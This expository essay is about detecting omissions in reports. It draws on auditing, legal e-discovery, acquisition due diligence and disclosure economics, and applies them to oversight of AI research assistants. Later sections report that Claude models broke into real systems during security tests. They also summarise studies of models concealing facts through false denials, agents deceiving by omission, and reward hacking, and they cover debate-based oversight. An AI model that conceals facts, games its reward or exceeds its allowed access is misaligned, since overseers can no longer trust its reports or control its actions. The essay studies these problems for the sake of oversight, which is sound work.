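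To find missing sales, the auditor starts in the warehouse, where staff fill in a numbered note for every shipment. The auditor draws 60 notes and looks for the sale matching each one in the ledger, a procedure called tracing. A shipment with no matching sale is an omission. In *AS 2315*, its standard on audit sampling, the PCAOB explains that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The sample has to come "from a source in which the omitted items are included."

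Auditors can look for omitted debts by checking later payments. A company might leave an $80,000 supplier bill out of its December accounts to make them look healthier. It still has to pay the supplier, and does so in February. An auditor who samples payments made after the year-end and checks what each was for may come across this one, see that the goods arrived in November, and find no matching debt in the December accounts.

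Sampling works much better here than in the data room. Nearly every shipping note should have a matching sale, so checking each one is a test for an omission, whereas very few of the unreported documents in the data room contained a missed clause. If the warehouse issued 2,400 notes and three in a sample of 60 (5%) have no matching sale, that suggests about 120 unrecorded shipments, with a 95% interval from roughly 25 to 330.

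A completeness test has to start outside the report, ideally from a list that someone else made for another purpose and whose entries should nearly all appear in the report. A buyer can often find such lists. For example, the target company's bank statements show which lenders it pays interest to, and each should have a loan agreement. If the finance director forgot one of these agreements, the interest payments would still lead the buyer to it. Payments from large customers lead to sales contracts in the same way.

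Two other rules in the PCAOB's sampling standard would help a buyer. The first covers items that the auditor cannot examine, for instance because the paperwork is missing. The auditor asks whether the conclusion would change if all of those items were wrong. If it would, the auditor should look for other evidence and consider whether the missing paperwork casts doubt on the managers' honesty. A buyer could treat unreadable scans the same way, by assuming that each one contains a deal-breaking clause and asking whether the deal would still make sense. The second rule is that auditors should examine an item individually if they cannot accept the risk of a sample missing it. A buyer might read every loan agreement and sample only the small supplier contracts.

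Tracing fails when the same person controls both records. A manager who ships goods at night without a note and keeps the cash leaves no trace in the warehouse or the ledger. A friendly creditor may also agree to wait for payment until the auditors have gone. Numbering the notes gives some protection, since a jump from 1,406 to 1,408 shows that one is missing.

### Lawyers who thought they had found three quarters

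Lawyers preparing for a trial rarely have a separate record of the relevant documents to check their search against. They search, read what comes back and decide whether they have enough. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how accurate those judgments were in a large corporate lawsuit.

The defence had about 40,000 documents, some 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM full-text search system. Two lawyers described the information they needed, and paralegals turned the descriptions into queries, revising each search until the lawyer who had asked for it was satisfied. The lawyers had said in advance that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents.

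Precision was simple to measure because the lawyers could judge the documents the search had returned. To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to sample the documents it had not returned. A random sample of the whole collection would have contained very few relevant documents, so they sampled parts of it that seemed likely to contain more. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that their own searches had missed them. The estimate left out relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so the true recall may have been even lower.

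Over 40 requests, an average of about 79% of the documents retrieved were relevant (precision), but the searches found only about 20% of all the relevant documents (recall). Blair reports in *Full Text Retrieval* (1986) that the searchers believed they were finding over 75% of the relevant documents. At those averages, a lawyer whose request had 100 relevant documents would see about 25 documents, 20 of them relevant. Because most of what the lawyer read was useful, the search probably looked better than it was.

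Much of the problem was vocabulary. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for the word "accident" together with the relevant names. People who blamed someone for the accident used that word, but those who had been involved in it tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", often without the names. The search was therefore more likely to miss documents by people who might have been at fault, which a lawyer would particularly want to read.

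Critics objected that the result came from one lawsuit and one early system, and that a search with such high precision will usually have low recall. The paralegals could have found more with broader queries, but they would also have had to read more irrelevant documents. Blair and Maron also did not test another method on the same documents, so their study does not show that human indexers would have done better. These objections limit how far the 20% recall figure can be generalized to other search software, but they do not explain why experienced lawyers overestimated their recall by a factor of almost four.

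Later software depends less on guessing the right words. In technology-assisted review, it learns from the lawyers' decisions, like the ranking software that systematic reviewers use. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared this approach with human reviewers on five requests from a public evaluation. The technology-assisted reviews averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, compared with 59.3% and 31.7% for the human reviewers.

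Those results came from two strong teams, one of them Cormack's own, so a typical law firm might not match them. But they show that reading everything does not guarantee high recall, because people overlook relevant documents or disagree about what is relevant. Even the better method missed almost a quarter of the relevant documents. Lawyers can now check for such losses with an elusion test on the discarded documents, but they seldom had a comparable figure when they relied on their own sense of having found enough.

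### When the seller fills the data room

In an acquisition, even a perfect search of the uploaded documents can miss contracts, because the seller chooses what to upload and may hold some back, like the two in the earlier example. Buyers deal with this by asking the seller questions and making the seller pay if an answer turns out to be wrong.

The buyer's lawyers usually begin by sending the seller a list of requests, such as one for every contract with a customer that provides more than 2% of revenue. If the seller leaves the folder for that request empty, it could mean that there are no such contracts or that nobody looked for them. A written reply of "none" is more useful because a single such contract would prove it false.

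Warranties apply the same idea to the purchase agreement. A warranty is a statement of fact for which the seller accepts liability, such as "Schedule 4 lists every contract that the other party may end if the company changes owners." The seller lists exceptions in disclosure schedules or, in Britain, a disclosure letter. If the two withheld contracts belong in Schedule 4 but are missing, the warranty is untrue and the buyer may be able to claim compensation. The warranty turns an omission into a commission error, but the buyer still doesn't know about the contracts at signing.

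A warranty gives the seller, who may well know about the two contracts, a reason to mention them. Suppose disclosing them would cut the price by $2 million. Without a warranty, the seller gains $2 million by keeping quiet. If the warranty gives the buyer a 70% chance of finding out in time and recovering the full sum, the seller's expected gain falls to $600,000, before legal costs. Silence is still profitable in this example, so a warranty doesn't prove that nothing is missing. A seller who expects to be caught, or who also faces a fraud claim, has much less to gain.

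An indemnity is a promise to reimburse a particular loss if it occurs. Buyers use it for problems they already know about, such as an unresolved tax dispute, because a seller who has disclosed a problem is usually no longer liable for it under the warranties. It can also cover a risk that neither side can assess before the deal closes.

The agreement normally limits these promises by setting a deadline for claims, a minimum claim size and a maximum total payout. The seller may warrant a fact only "so far as the seller is aware", so the buyer bears the cost of an honest oversight. A seller that has already paid the proceeds to its own shareholders may have no money left to pay a claim.

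Sellers often ask the buyer to accept everything in the data room as disclosed, which is risky for a buyer who uses an AI assistant. If the buyer agrees, the buyer bears any loss from the six clauses that the assistant missed, because the seller did provide those documents. The seller remains liable for the two contracts that were never uploaded. Buyers therefore try to insist on fair disclosure, which requires the seller to describe an exception clearly enough for the buyer to understand it. Otherwise, a seller could hide a bad contract among 12,000 documents and owe nothing when the assistant failed to find it.

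Few published tests of AI contract review count missed clauses separately from other mistakes. The academic benchmark *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts them separately for 19 language models, using commercial contracts in which lawyers had already marked 41 kinds of clause. The model receives a contract and a question about one kind of clause, and must either copy out the relevant text or answer "no related clause". That answer is an omission if the lawyers had marked a clause of that kind.

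The models with downloadable weights gave that wrong answer more often than the proprietary ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had too little confidence in what they found or did not search thoroughly enough. Reasoning before answering did not fix this and made the answers less correct overall. Newer models have replaced all of those tested and may do better, but the contracts are public and may be in their training data.

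The benchmark is easier than due diligence because someone has already picked the contract and asked about the right kind of clause. If misses were independent, even an assistant that missed one relevant clause in twenty would have a 21% chance of finding all of thirty deal-breaking clauses.

### Silence and half-truths

A company that sells shares to the public cannot negotiate warranties with every investor, so the law sets disclosure duties. The legal consequences of an omission can depend on what else the company said. The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, decided in April 2024.

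Macquarie owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy, high-sulphur fuel. A United Nations shipping rule, IMO 2020, was about to limit sulphur in ships' fuel, which threatened demand for storage. Item 303, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation, requires companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results. Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie for failing to disclose how much of its storage business depended on this oil.

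The trial court dismissed the claim, but an appeals court allowed it, reasoning that the omission alone could be enough. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Moab had relied on Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule that forbids leaving out facts when doing so makes a company's statements misleading. The Court held that the rule "covers half-truths, not pure omissions." It compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert, which is true but gives a false impression.

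Companies can still be held liable for omissions after the decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.*, notes that the Court contrasted the rule with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. That section creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Another firm, Patterson Belknap, points out in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* that the SEC can still act against companies that omit required information. Investors can also still sue if an omission makes something else in the company's filings misleading.

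Many of the omissions that matter most in a synthesis resemble half-truths, as when the review of school meals cites only the seven favourable trials or the report quotes the loan agreement without the side letter. The six missing clauses are a less clear case, because whether the list of 24 is false depends on its heading. It is false under "All change-of-control clauses in the data room", but under "Change-of-control clauses we noticed" it is true and implies little about the rest. A reader who wants to hold someone responsible for omissions should therefore ask for a written statement of what the search covered.

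### A reviewer who reads the private version

An outsider who has read the unredacted material can tell readers whether the published version gives a fair impression. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried this with its *Risk Report* (2026). It published the report in August with some passages removed and gave the internal version to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's first assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In that section, Anthropic argues that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from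 the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could not have discovered this by checking every statement in the public report.

Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check. They also say they worked only from the internal report, so they could see what Anthropic had removed for publication but not what its staff had left out of the internal version. The same limit applies to a buyer's lawyer who compares a summary with a full due-diligence report without opening the data room.

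METR had much wider access for two further assessments, which it published on November 5. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns AI that speeds up AI development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions described the speed-up differently. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and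 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about whether the true factor was above or below two.

For the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the table know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. According to Brinsa, METR itself thought readers had to trust it more than was ideal.

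A reviewer can also certify that redactions don't hide anything important to its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four AI companies, METR states that it knew of no such redacted information beyond what the report notes. This assurance covers only the information that the companies showed METR, so it cannot rule out records that they never handed over.

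Outside reviewers may also catch omissions that have nothing to do with secrecy. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reader could make the same mistake with a blank in a due-diligence report. METR considered the risk report's evidence inadequate, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

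### Finding a gap while preparing the files

Assembling records for an outsider sometimes exposes an omission before the outsider has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these incidents and how it missed another.

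Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It used an AI agent to find these transcripts because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have uncovered this incident, because the missing transcripts were not among them.

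Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Starting from a much wider set of records was the right correction, for the same reason that an auditor looks beyond the ledger. Finding all four known incidents again is a useful known-item test, but a very small one. A search that found only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incident.

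About 472 million transcripts never reached the second stage, and an investigator would learn little about incidents this rare from a random sample of them. A list made for another purpose would be more useful, such as the network provider's record of every outside connection from the test machines. The investigator could take each connection and look for the transcript that explains it, as an auditor takes a shipping note and looks for the matching recorded sale.

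## Deliberate omission and critics rewarded for finding it

An auditor who traces shipping notes to the ledger will find a missing sale whether a clerk forgot it or a manager hid it. A reader without such a record has to judge what it means when a report doesn't mention something, which depends partly on what the reporter wanted. Sellers, for example, want a high price, and a language model may leave out whatever its training did not reward. Economists have studied when readers can learn the truth from someone who would rather withhold it, and AI researchers have tested whether a rival with the opposite interest can help reveal it.

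### Reading the worst into silence

Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth $100 million, $80 million or $60 million to a buyer, depending on how many customers could leave after a sale. The seller knows the true value and can either prove it by producing the customer contracts or stay silent, but cannot lie.

If the buyer offers a silent seller the average, $80 million, the owner of a $100 million company will produce the contracts. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller's company is worth $60 million or $80 million and will offer the average, $70 million, so the owner of the $80 million company does better by disclosing too. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, the buyer ends up offering a silent seller $60 million, and the owner of the $60 million company gains nothing by hiding the contracts.

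In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. He credits the economist Sanford Grossman, who published his own article on disclosure the same year, with essentially the same argument. A seller can always disclose, so no seller accepts less than the product is worth. If buyers' estimates are right on average, no seller can get more either, because another would then have to get less. Every seller therefore gets exactly what the product is worth, and silence conceals nothing that would change the buyer's decision.

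Milgrom points out that this assumes a lot, because the buyer in his model can verify both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### Why research reports do not unravel

The buyer with 24 findings cannot verify that statement, because a missing clause may be one that the assistant never found. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the common theme of later economic models is that unravelling fails when the reader doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that there is no more.

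The effect on the price can be large. Suppose half of all sellers have never reviewed their customer contracts, and the buyer cannot tell which ones. Out of six typical sellers, three know nothing and the other three own companies worth $100 million, $80 million and $60 million. The first two of those three disclose. The silent group is then three uninformed sellers, whose companies are worth $80 million on average, and one seller who is hiding bad contracts:

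(3 × 80 + 60) / 4 = 75.

The buyer pays $75 million for a company worth $60 million because they can't tell the silent seller from one who hadn't looked. Even if only one seller in ten were uninformed, the buyer would pay a silent seller $65 million.

A literature review can hide results in the same way. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who runs one experiment in public, may then run others in private, and discloses only the results that help its case. The reader cannot see how many private experiments the sender ran. A review's reader is in this position if the author describes the main search but not later searches whose results they dropped.

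The cost of disclosure can also stop the unravelling. If producing the contracts would cost the seller $12 million, perhaps by revealing customers' names to a competitor, the owner of the $80 million company would get $68 million by disclosing and $70 million by staying silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this result to two papers from the early 1980s, in which everyone whose news is worse than some threshold keeps quiet.

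Readers of a summary can also take in only so many facts, a problem Milgrom analysed. If a buyer can take in only k facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. A sceptical buyer can infer only that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. If an advocate for school meals summarises the ten trials and has room for seven, the summary will contain the seven in which attendance rose by 0.3 days a week. A reader who knows that ten trials exist can work out that the other three did no better, but not whether attendance in those three rose by 0.2 days or, as actually happened, fell by 0.5.

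To assume the worst, a reader also has to know what the reporter would like to hide. That is obvious when the reporter is selling a company, but much less obvious when the reporter is an AI assistant.

A processing log restores part of the argument. If the log shows that the assistant read a supplier contract in full, the buyer knows that it had the information. If the assistant then doesn't mention the clause, it must have judged that the clause didn't matter or had a worse reason for leaving it out.

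### Readers who trust silence

Unravelling also depends on sceptical readers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although theory predicts that they would disclose nearly everything.

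Withholding made sense for the senders because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected the others to do. The senders' expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

The receivers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback. Laboratory players can learn from feedback over many rounds, but the reader of a due-diligence report may discover an omission years later or never. Experience with such reports is therefore unlikely to make readers sceptical enough.

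### When leaving things out pays

Tests of AI agents judge whether an omission was deliberate by what the agent had already seen, rather than by its motive. *DecepEval* (2026) counts an omission as deception if the agent observed a serious failure, had a duty to report it, and could mislead the recipient by leaving it out. *AgentDecept* (2026) requires evidence that the agent knew the fact before its first misleading turn. A reader who sees only the finished report cannot apply either standard, which is another reason to keep the log.

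What a report's recipient already knows may affect whether a model conceals a fact. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found that two models' preference for concealing a fact was 33 and 13 percentage points stronger when the recipient didn't already know it. The models concealed the fact by falsely denying it, so the result may not carry over to omissions.

Training can also produce omissions without any such preference. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes a model trained to write records of chest X-rays, with an AI judge's scores as its reward. Its records covered an average of 2.2 findings from a list of 12 before training and exactly one afterwards, in a single training run. A follow-up subtracted 0.25 times the share of the 12 findings that a record left out, so leaving out 11 would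 lower the reward by about 0.23. This penalty requires the list of 12, and the buyer of a company has no equivalent list.

### A second party with the opposite interest

If readers are too trusting and have no list, someone else may be willing to point out what is missing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (working paper 1985, journal version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed. If the decision maker is neither, competition is generally not enough, but sufficiently opposed interests among the parties can make up for much of what the decision maker lacks.

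Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition for full disclosure as requiring that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Suppose a naive buyer assumes that any company is worth $80 million until someone proves otherwise. The seller gains from a high price, and a critic earns more as the price falls. If the company is worth $100 million, the seller produces the contracts that prove it, and if it is worth $60 million, the critic does. If it is worth $80 million, the buyer is already right. The buyer reaches the correct price in all three cases without having to infer anything from either party's silence.

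If the critic were the seller's bank, which earns a commission on the price, two parties would still compete for the buyer's attention, but neither would reveal that the company is worth only $60 million. A second AI assistant would be no better if its reward also depended on pleasing the seller.

The critic in this example already knows the truth and can prove it, whereas a critic working in a data room has to search for it first.

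### Debate and the missing document

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge that they have given the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

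One of their examples is a question about where to go on holiday. If one agent answers "Alaska", the judge can't tell whether there is a better destination. If a rival then answers "Bali", the judge only has to compare those two places and never sees a list of every destination. The first agent can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the rival can reply that an expedited passport takes two weeks.

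A claim of completeness has the same structure. Let x be the report and y any document in the data room, and let H(x, y) be true if y contains no clause that x missed. The report is complete if

∀y H(x, y),

that is, if H is true for every document. Checking this for every unreported document would take the judge about 1,000 hours. A rival who has found one of the six missed clauses names the document, and the judge opens it and settles the matter in five minutes. If the document contains no such clause, the judge rejects the challenge just as quickly. The rival has supplied the witness that the report could not.

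Some omissions are spread across so many documents that no single one can prove them. Suppose a report puts the company's total exposure to penalty clauses at $3 million when the true figure is $9 million, divided among hundreds of small contracts. Irving and colleagues describe a method for disputes over a total, using the example of counting prime numbers. In the data room, the assistant would first state how much of its $3 million comes from the first 6,000 documents and how much from the last 6,000. The rival says which half is wrong, and the assistant divides that half again. They repeat this until they disagree about a single document, which takes at most 14 divisions. The judge only has to check the addition at each step and read that document.

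Irving and colleagues tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small program that received only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. Two opposing players then chose the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The dishonest player could not invent pixels, so it could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the dishonest player had to name its false answer in advance, but on only 74.4% when it did not. A buyer can use the same precaution by making the assistant commit to covering "all change-of-control clauses in the data room" before the critic starts.

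The remaining errors in that test involve missing evidence. The players could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, and the false claims that succeeded were mostly that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where the 8 would have a stroke, but the rules did not allow it. Critics in a data room need to be able to show not only documents but also gaps, such as an empty folder where the loan agreements should be.

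### What critics have found in practice

In an early experiment, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked people to list as many faults as they could in short summaries, each about one aspect of a passage. Some people also saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model, which they could adopt or edit.

People who were shown a model's criticisms found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. Most of the criticisms concerned missing content. In one example, the model criticized a summary that described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the story took place in a video game.

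To check that people were not just accepting bad suggestions from the models, Saunders and colleagues had some writers put a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw in their summaries. Readers found that flaw 27% of the time without the models' help and 45% of the time with it. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without. The biggest increase was in minor faults, although people also found more of the serious ones. The models are now very old, and even with their help people missed the deliberate flaw more than half the time.

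Newer experiments mostly test for wrong answers instead of omissions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with its answer, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the judge's accuracy in three of five model pairs, and the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those three. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

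One independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suggests that a buyer could have the assistant write the report, a critic name what is missing, and a person open the documents the critic names.

Elasky and colleagues also explain part of a disagreement among earlier studies. Debate helped more when only the debaters could read a text than when the judge could read it too, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. That weakens the case for debate as a general way to supervise AI, but someone worried about omissions needs help finding evidence.

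Human judges may benefit more reliably than model judges from hearing a second model argue against the first. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single model argued for one answer and the judges could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking an assistant whether its own report is complete may be just as unhelpful.

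Even after the debates, more than four in ten human judgments were wrong. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. A buyer who relies on an AI critic therefore has some reason to keep a human judge.

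### A critic that finds nothing

A critic can prove that a report is incomplete. But when the critic reports no omissions, the buyer doesn't know whether it looked for any, which is also the problem with a seller's silence.

Let c be the chance that the report is complete before the critic starts, and s the chance that the critic would find at least one omission in an incomplete report. If the judge rejects all false alarms, the chance that the report is complete after the critic finds nothing is

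c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − s)).

If c is 40%, a report that passes a critic that never finds anything still has a 40% chance of being complete. That chance rises to 57% if the critic would expose half of incomplete reports, and to 87% if it would expose 90%. A buyer who does not know s, the share of incomplete reports the critic would expose, cannot tell from a lack of findings which of these critics checked the report.

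Paying the critic only for omissions it finds makes the problem worse. Suppose reading a document costs the critic $1. If the report has missed six clauses, a critic reading at random will read about 1,700 documents on average before finding one, so the search isn't worthwhile for a reward below about $1,700. If the report has missed only one clause, the average rises to about 6,000 documents. The critic therefore has the least reason to search the best reports, and may give up early on all of them.

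A buyer can deal with this by paying for the search itself, adding a bonus for each confirmed omission, and requiring a log of what the critic read. The buyer can also measure s indirectly by deleting ten of the 24 findings before handing over the report, then counting how many the critic restores. If it restores eight, its detection rate is about 80% per clause, though with only ten deletions the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The rate for real omissions is probably lower, because the first assistant had already found the deleted clauses.

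### Critics with the same blind spots

A critic that uses the assistant's search terms will miss the same contracts. It may also be bad at noticing omissions in general, like the judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* when they gave a single overall verdict.

A critic can be useful even when it is the same model that wrote the summary. Saunders and colleagues used one model for both tasks, and people found more faults with its help. But that critic was given the whole passage, so it did not have to search for the relevant text. In a data room, a critic could repeat the writer's failed search, so the buyer would do better to start it somewhere else, such as the company's bank payments or a different index of the documents. Using another developer's model may also help, although models trained on similar text can share errors.

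Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A buyer could therefore ask the critic separately whether anything is missing. A "yes" without an example doesn't prove an omission, but it is a reason to search further.

### Too many trivial complaints

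Every summary leaves out most of its source, so a critic can always find something missing. A critic rewarded for each missing item may list hundreds of routine clauses and hide the important one among them. The large increase in minor faults in the 2022 experiment shows this is a realistic concern.

The buyer can limit it by defining what matters before the critic starts and charging for rejected complaints. If a confirmed omission earns R and a rejected one costs P, the critic gains on average by naming an item only if its chance of acceptance, q, satisfies

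q > P / (R + P).

With a reward of $2,000 and a charge of $500, the threshold is 20%. Even if every complaint only just met it, the judge would read five documents for each real omission, which would take 25 minutes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a related rule on mathematics problems, where the critic wins only if the first model's answer is wrong and the judge is told to ignore persuasive language. Carro and colleagues report that this kind of training reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

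Limiting the number of omissions a critic can report also helps, provided that the reward rises with the importance of the omission. Just as a salesman with room for three facts misleads by picking the three most favourable, a critic with the opposite interest and room for three omissions should pick the three most damaging.

The critic can also mislead by choosing which facts to present. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines this with detective stories in which both sides must keep to the facts but present those that favour their own suspect. In the data room, a critic might correctly point out that the report missed a customer's right to end its contract after a sale, without mentioning a later amendment that removed the right. The assistant needs a chance to reply by pointing to the amendment. Extra rounds added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments,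 where the judge could already see the whole problem, but this reply would bring in a document that the judge had not seen. The judge would then read only two of the 12,000 documents, the contract and the amendment.

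## How to divide checking effort between claims and gaps

Someone overseeing an AI research assistant has to decide how many hours to spend checking what a report states and how many to spend looking for what it may have missed. The best split depends on how long each check takes, what the assistant recorded, and how easily someone can repeat the search.

### Twenty hours to check one review

Suppose the ministry's assistant writes a review of school meals that covers 40 trials and has 130 citations. Its searches returned 2,440 records, and it discarded 2,400. An official has 20 hours to check the review. The official doesn't know that six citations don't support the statements they're attached to, or that ten relevant trials are missing. The assistant wrongly discarded five of these trials and never retrieved the other five.

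Studies of reviewers' working time give rough estimates of how long searching and screening take. *Reducing waste in collection of quality-of-life data through better reporting* assumes that a slow reviewer screens 120 titles and abstracts an hour, or one every 30 seconds. Getting a full text takes four minutes and screening it takes five, so opening a citation takes about nine minutes. For a small fresh search, *Development of a Search Strategy for an Evidence Based Retrieval Service* reports an average of 147 minutes per question, including screening the results.

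| | All on citations | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Citations opened | 130 (19.5 hours) | 40 (6 hours) |
| Comparing the assistant's log with the agreed scope | – | 1 hour |
| Discarded records screened | – | 720 (6 hours) |
| Fresh searches | – | 2 (5 hours) |
| Full texts of possible omissions read | – | 13 (2 hours) |
| **Wrong citations found, out of 6** | 6 | about 2 |
| **Missing trials found, out of 10** | 0 | about 4 |

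Under the first plan, the official catches every wrong citation, provided they recognise each one as wrong, but finds a missing trial only if they happen to notice it in a source's reference list.

The split has a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong citation. It also covers 720 of the discarded records, or 30% of them. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, report that a person screening alone misses 13% of relevant studies. The official would therefore find about 1.3 of the five wrongly discarded trials on average, with a 78% chance of finding at least one. The table also assumes that the two fresh searches find half of the five trials that the assistant never retrieved. This is a guess, and it would be far too high if those trials were in a language that none of the searches covered.

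The split leaves about four wrong citations in the review but finds about four missing trials. The official also learns that the search has a problem, which the first plan cannot reveal. Spending all the time on citations makes more sense when a single false statement would do serious damage, or when an early sample contains several errors. The official could check 20 citations first, which takes three hours. If a fifth of all the citations were wrong, there would be about a 99% chance of finding at least one in that sample, and the official could send the review back without spending the other 17 hours.

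Faster readers have less need to choose. *Reducing waste* also gives fast rates of 308 abstracts an hour and four and a half minutes for a full text. At those rates, the official could open all 130 citations and still do everything in the split within 20 hours. A fresh search to the standard of a systematic review would be harder to fit in. *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of medical librarians, found that they spent an average of 26.9 hours on their part of a review. In the time studies pooled by *Evaluation of a new method for librarian‐mediated literature searches for systematic reviews*, creating the search strategy took a median of 12.8 hours. The new method cut this to one hour.

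Relevant documents are much rarer in the data room, so the buyer would do better to spend the 20 hours on unreadable files and on contracts that the bank statements point to than on a random sample.

### What to ask for before the search starts

The official can screen discarded records only if the assistant kept them. The official has to ask the assistant to keep them before the work starts, because they may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

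The assistant should also define the scope before it searches. If it does so afterwards, it can narrow the question to fit what it found, for example to trials in primary schools published in English since 2015. Trials outside that definition would no longer count as omissions. Dating the scope lets the reader see any such change.

Systematic reviewers have a standard for the rest of the search record, PRISMA-S (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021). This 16-item checklist extends PRISMA, the usual reporting standard for systematic reviews. Reviewers should report each database and the platform used to search it, any limits or filters, the date of each search, and the number of records from each source. They should also include their queries "copied and pasted exactly as run." The checklist also covers study registers and any experts or manufacturers the team contacted.

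PRISMA-S only covers how to report a search, so a badly designed search could comply with all 16 items. A compliant review also only has to report the number of records found, but someone looking for omissions needs the records themselves.

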